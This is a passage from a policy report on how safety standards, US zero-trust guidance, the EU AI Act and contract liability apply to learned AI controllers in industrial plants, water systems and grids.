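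The standard also sets levels of protection based on the kind of attacker each level should withstand. The lower levels are meant for attackers with general skills, and the higher ones for attackers with specialist knowledge of industrial systems. AI tools now supply some of that knowledge, as they did in Monterrey, so an owner who chose a low level because few attackers were specialists should reconsider that choice.

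IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic equipment working correctly. It sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. At the third level, a function that rarely has to act must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the cases where it is needed. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Engineers therefore rely on failure data for the hardware and, for the software, on a strict development process that traces every part of the program to a written requirement.

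A neural network fits this process badly because its behaviour comes from data, and no particular part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "close the valve above 9.5 metres". Engineers must also reassess a safety function after a modification, so a network retrained daily would need a new assessment each day.

The usual answer is to keep the learned component out of the safety function, as at Yokkaichi, where the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The learned controller can still affect safety by changing how often the plant needs its safety system. Suppose a plant needs that system once in ten years, and the system fails 1 time in 1,000. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. If a learned controller runs the process closer to its limit and the plant needs the safety system every year, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years, even though the safety system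 hasn't changed. Engineers should therefore recalculate how often the plant will need its safety system before they let a controller run the process closer to its limit.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, writes mandatory rules for large power stations and high-voltage lines, and regulators can fine owners who break them. One rule, CIP-005, requires anyone who connects from outside to go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. Help Net Security's *AppGate gives OT supervisors live monitoring and session termination controls* (2026) describes a product that records these sessions as evidence of compliance.

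A cloud controller that sends setpoints cannot confirm a login on a phone. CIP-005 handles links between machines separately and requires owners of the more important systems to be able to see and cut a vendor's connection. However, it does not require a check that a setpoint arriving over a permitted link is sensible. Most local distribution networks fall outside the grid rules, so a learned voltage controller like the one Chung and Zhang simulated would probably not be covered.

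### NIST's plans and the zero-trust guidance

NIST has begun work on some of these gaps. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will apply NIST's general AI risk framework to plants and networks. Its examples include monitoring systems that resist adversarial inputs and detect when conditions leave the range for which the systems were verified, and optimisers that degrade gracefully and alert a supervisor. NIST is seeking contributions from industry, and the note does not yet contain a test or threshold that an operator could apply.

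American agencies have published more on zero trust, which assumes that an intruder may already be inside the network and so requires continual checks on every user, device and connection. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, a Pentagon document from November 2025 lists 105 activities for operational technology (OT) and treats 84 of them as the minimum. In April 2026, CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written with three government departments and the FBI. It describes the "blanket application" of office IT tools to OT as neither reasonable nor feasible, according to 24x7 Magazine.

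The NSA added its own guidance on 8 October 2026, mainly for defence networks and their suppliers. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes that the announcement sets no deadline. The NSA also warns that AI in operational technology creates new opportunities for disruption, according to Executive Gov.

Under zero trust, a learned controller would have its own identity and permission to change only its own setpoints, so an intruder on a neighbouring computer could not easily impersonate it. But a controller with a poisoned policy would still pass every identity check, because its identity is valid.

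Automatically cutting off suspicious activity, as is common in offices, is also risky in a plant. Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate warned in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* that automatic remediation could interrupt a base's supply of clean water. He recommends recording vendors' sessions and letting a supervisor end them. Appgate's product offers both, and it blocks a session if the recording does not start. This gives investigators complete records, but a broken recorder could keep out an engineer needed in an emergency, so operators should plan for that.

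### When EU law treats AI as a safety component

Unlike the guidance above, the EU's AI Act is binding, and it reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, or because it has a purpose that the Act lists. The list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

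In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the vendor, determines the purpose. A system that only optimises performance or automates a task has no safety function.

The Act's own explanation of safety components is narrower for infrastructure. In the passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these components directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the result "a narrow gateway". The table lists some draft examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

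| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | An AI pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting maintenance needs of a pipeline |
| Electricity | Finding anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning of likely outages; watching network traffic for intruders |
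| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the lights |

In the traffic examples, the classification depends on the component's authority, but the electricity examples are harder to reconcile. The European Commission classifies a program that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check as not high-risk, although it is close to the high-risk example. It also excludes a 15-minute forecast of grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to harm, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

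A learned controller can therefore face lighter rules than a sensor in the same plant. For example, a program might schedule a waterworks' pumps to save electricity. Its purpose is optimisation, which suggests it is not high-risk. But if it failed and the pressure fell, contaminated water could enter the pipes, so it might meet the part of the definition about dangerous failures. For products, the European Commission gives a similar example of a program that optimises chemical spraying on farmland and could endanger people nearby. The explanation for infrastructure is narrower, which favours the pump scheduler's vendor because the scheduler does not directly protect anything.

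The European Commission cannot settle such a case, because its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some cases are easier. The list covers heating but not cooling, so it would not include the chiller controller, and it does not include chemical plants.

Components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. The Commission's example is a system that monitors the grid's communication traffic, alerts security staff, and works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. The status of a detector that compares sensor readings with a model is less clear. If a vendor sold it only as an intrusion alarm, it would probably stay outside the high-risk category. It would no longer serve only cybersecurity if operators also used it to decide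 when a fault required a shutdown. Whether the exclusion applies could therefore depend on the purpose stated in the program's documentation.

### Duties, and the delay to 2027

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, and make it record events automatically. The system must also allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Security includes protection against attacks on the AI itself, and Recital 76 mentions training data as a target. A product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

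The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, takes on the provider's duties. A utility that bought a pump optimiser and started relying on it to prevent overflows might therefore legally become its provider.

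A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and the authorities can ask to see it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The regulation also moved AI in machinery to the separate machinery rules, which must offer a consistent level of protection by August 2028.

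A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. OT equipment stays in service so long that a controller installed just before the deadline could still be exempt in 2040. The regulation's explanation of this exemption does not mention retraining. Daily retraining changes a network's weights but arguably not its design, so a controller could come to behave quite differently and remain exempt.

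### Whether existing practice is enough

Some practitioners think industry already has the rules it needs. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says a plant that follows IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". The network blocks the AI from communicating outside its zone unless the operator allows it. Lee Coffey of the automation company Rockwell agrees that AI does not fundamentally change how to manage security.

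An IBM survey cited in the article gives them some support. It found that 13% of the organisations surveyed had reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. However, these were office systems, and the survey does not show how many breaches better controls would have prevented.

Other suppliers in the same article call for further precautions. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty points out that designers of older control systems did not have AI components in mind, and he wants operators to validate outside models before installing them. Mike Carr of Xona Systems recommends keeping AI tools away from direct access to production equipment and having a person approve the changes the tools propose.

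CISA and ASD's ACSC identify two further gaps: international AI standards are broadly written for office IT, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require. But the agencies also tell owners to bring AI into their existing security frameworks, so they disagree with Reynolds less than it first appears.

Reynolds is right about unwanted connections, which were also the main weakness in the water attacks of 2026. His argument does not cover errors inside the zone. If someone poisons a controller's training data, or the controller acts on a false level reading, every device may still communicate as the operator intended. An operator who follows IEC 62443 still needs independent measurements, tests of the policy and a safety system that does not depend on the policy.

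### Calls for binding rules

After the summer's attacks, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group whose members include security vendors, asked CISA for a binding directive. Greig reports that the October proposal would require each federal civilian agency to name an official responsible for OT, list its equipment, separate its networks, control remote access and verify its backups. These agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, which have their own ventilation, power and water systems.

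The directive would not bind the private companies and local utilities that run most of the infrastructure discussed here. The coalition hopes they would treat it as a sign of what the government considers good practice. That is a weak incentive for a small water utility without the staff or money to comply. However, naming one responsible official would cost little and would help where different departments own the equipment and the network.

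In November the OT Cyber Coalition made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, groups them into basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences, and resilience during disruption. Vendors stand to gain from more spending on AI-enabled defences, so those recommendations need the most independent scrutiny. The concern about resilience has support from outside the industry. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks.

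### Who answers for a failure

Suppose a vendor's learned controller runs on a cloud company's computers and sets the flow into a utility's 10-metre water tank every five minutes. An integrator built the gateway between the cloud and the PLC. If the tank overflows, an investigator can look for the cause by examining the signals sent and received in each direction, which Teixeira and colleagues treated as separate quantities.

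| What the logs and an inspection show | Probable cause | Who has to explain it first |
|---|---|---|
| The tank was full, but its sensor sent 8 m | A faulty or falsified sensor | Operator |
| The sensor sent 10 m, but the controller received 8 m | Data changed or delayed on the way | Cloud company or integrator, depending on the part of the link |
| The controller received 10 m and asked for more water | A bad policy or a missing limit | AI vendor, or the operator if it never specified the limit |
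| The controller asked for no flow, but the PLC received a command for full flow | A gateway fault or an intruder | Integrator |
| The PLC received the right command, but the valve stayed open | A stuck valve | Operator |

If only the vendor keeps logs, it controls most of the evidence about its mistake. Each party should therefore record what it sent and received, and the operator should have a copy that the others can't alter. The clocks must also agree, because if one is five minutes off, a command can appear to respond to the wrong reading.

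Storing the logs is not a serious obstacle at this speed. The chiller controller used 50 readings and 12 outputs, which come to about 6.5 million numbers a year, or roughly 50 megabytes. The operator also needs to keep the version of the model that made each decision, which means 365 versions a year if the model is retrained daily. If the controller sometimes experiments, the log should mark which actions were experiments.

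CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise an investigator may find only that "the operator's account" changed a setpoint. The six months of logs required by the AI Act may be too short. In the earlier example of a detector with a one-year average, slow falsification took two years to reach its full effect, so six months of logs would not show when it began.

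The agencies advise operators to use contracts to require vendors to disclose where AI is embedded in their products, where the models run, and how they use plant data. Vendors should also have to report signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts with cloud companies should define who is responsible for access, data protection, audits and incident response.

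The party at fault may not pay for most of the damage. Suppose the vendor charges €100,000 a year, its contract limits its liability to one year's fees, and the overflow causes €5 million of damage. Even if the vendor admits its policy was entirely to blame, it pays 2% and the utility bears the rest. An operator should compare that potential loss, and the cost of insuring against it, with the expected energy saving.

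Such a limit applies between the two companies, but generally not to a resident whose house floods. The resident can usually seek compensation from the utility, and in the EU perhaps from the vendor too. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries and damage to private property caused by a defect, without proving negligence. It does not cover property used only for business, so the utility would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of its own pumps.

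The agencies also advise operators to keep the right to disable AI features, and to ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor. Without those terms, an operator who suspects a problem with the controller might have to wait for the vendor to switch it off, while remaining responsible for the tank.
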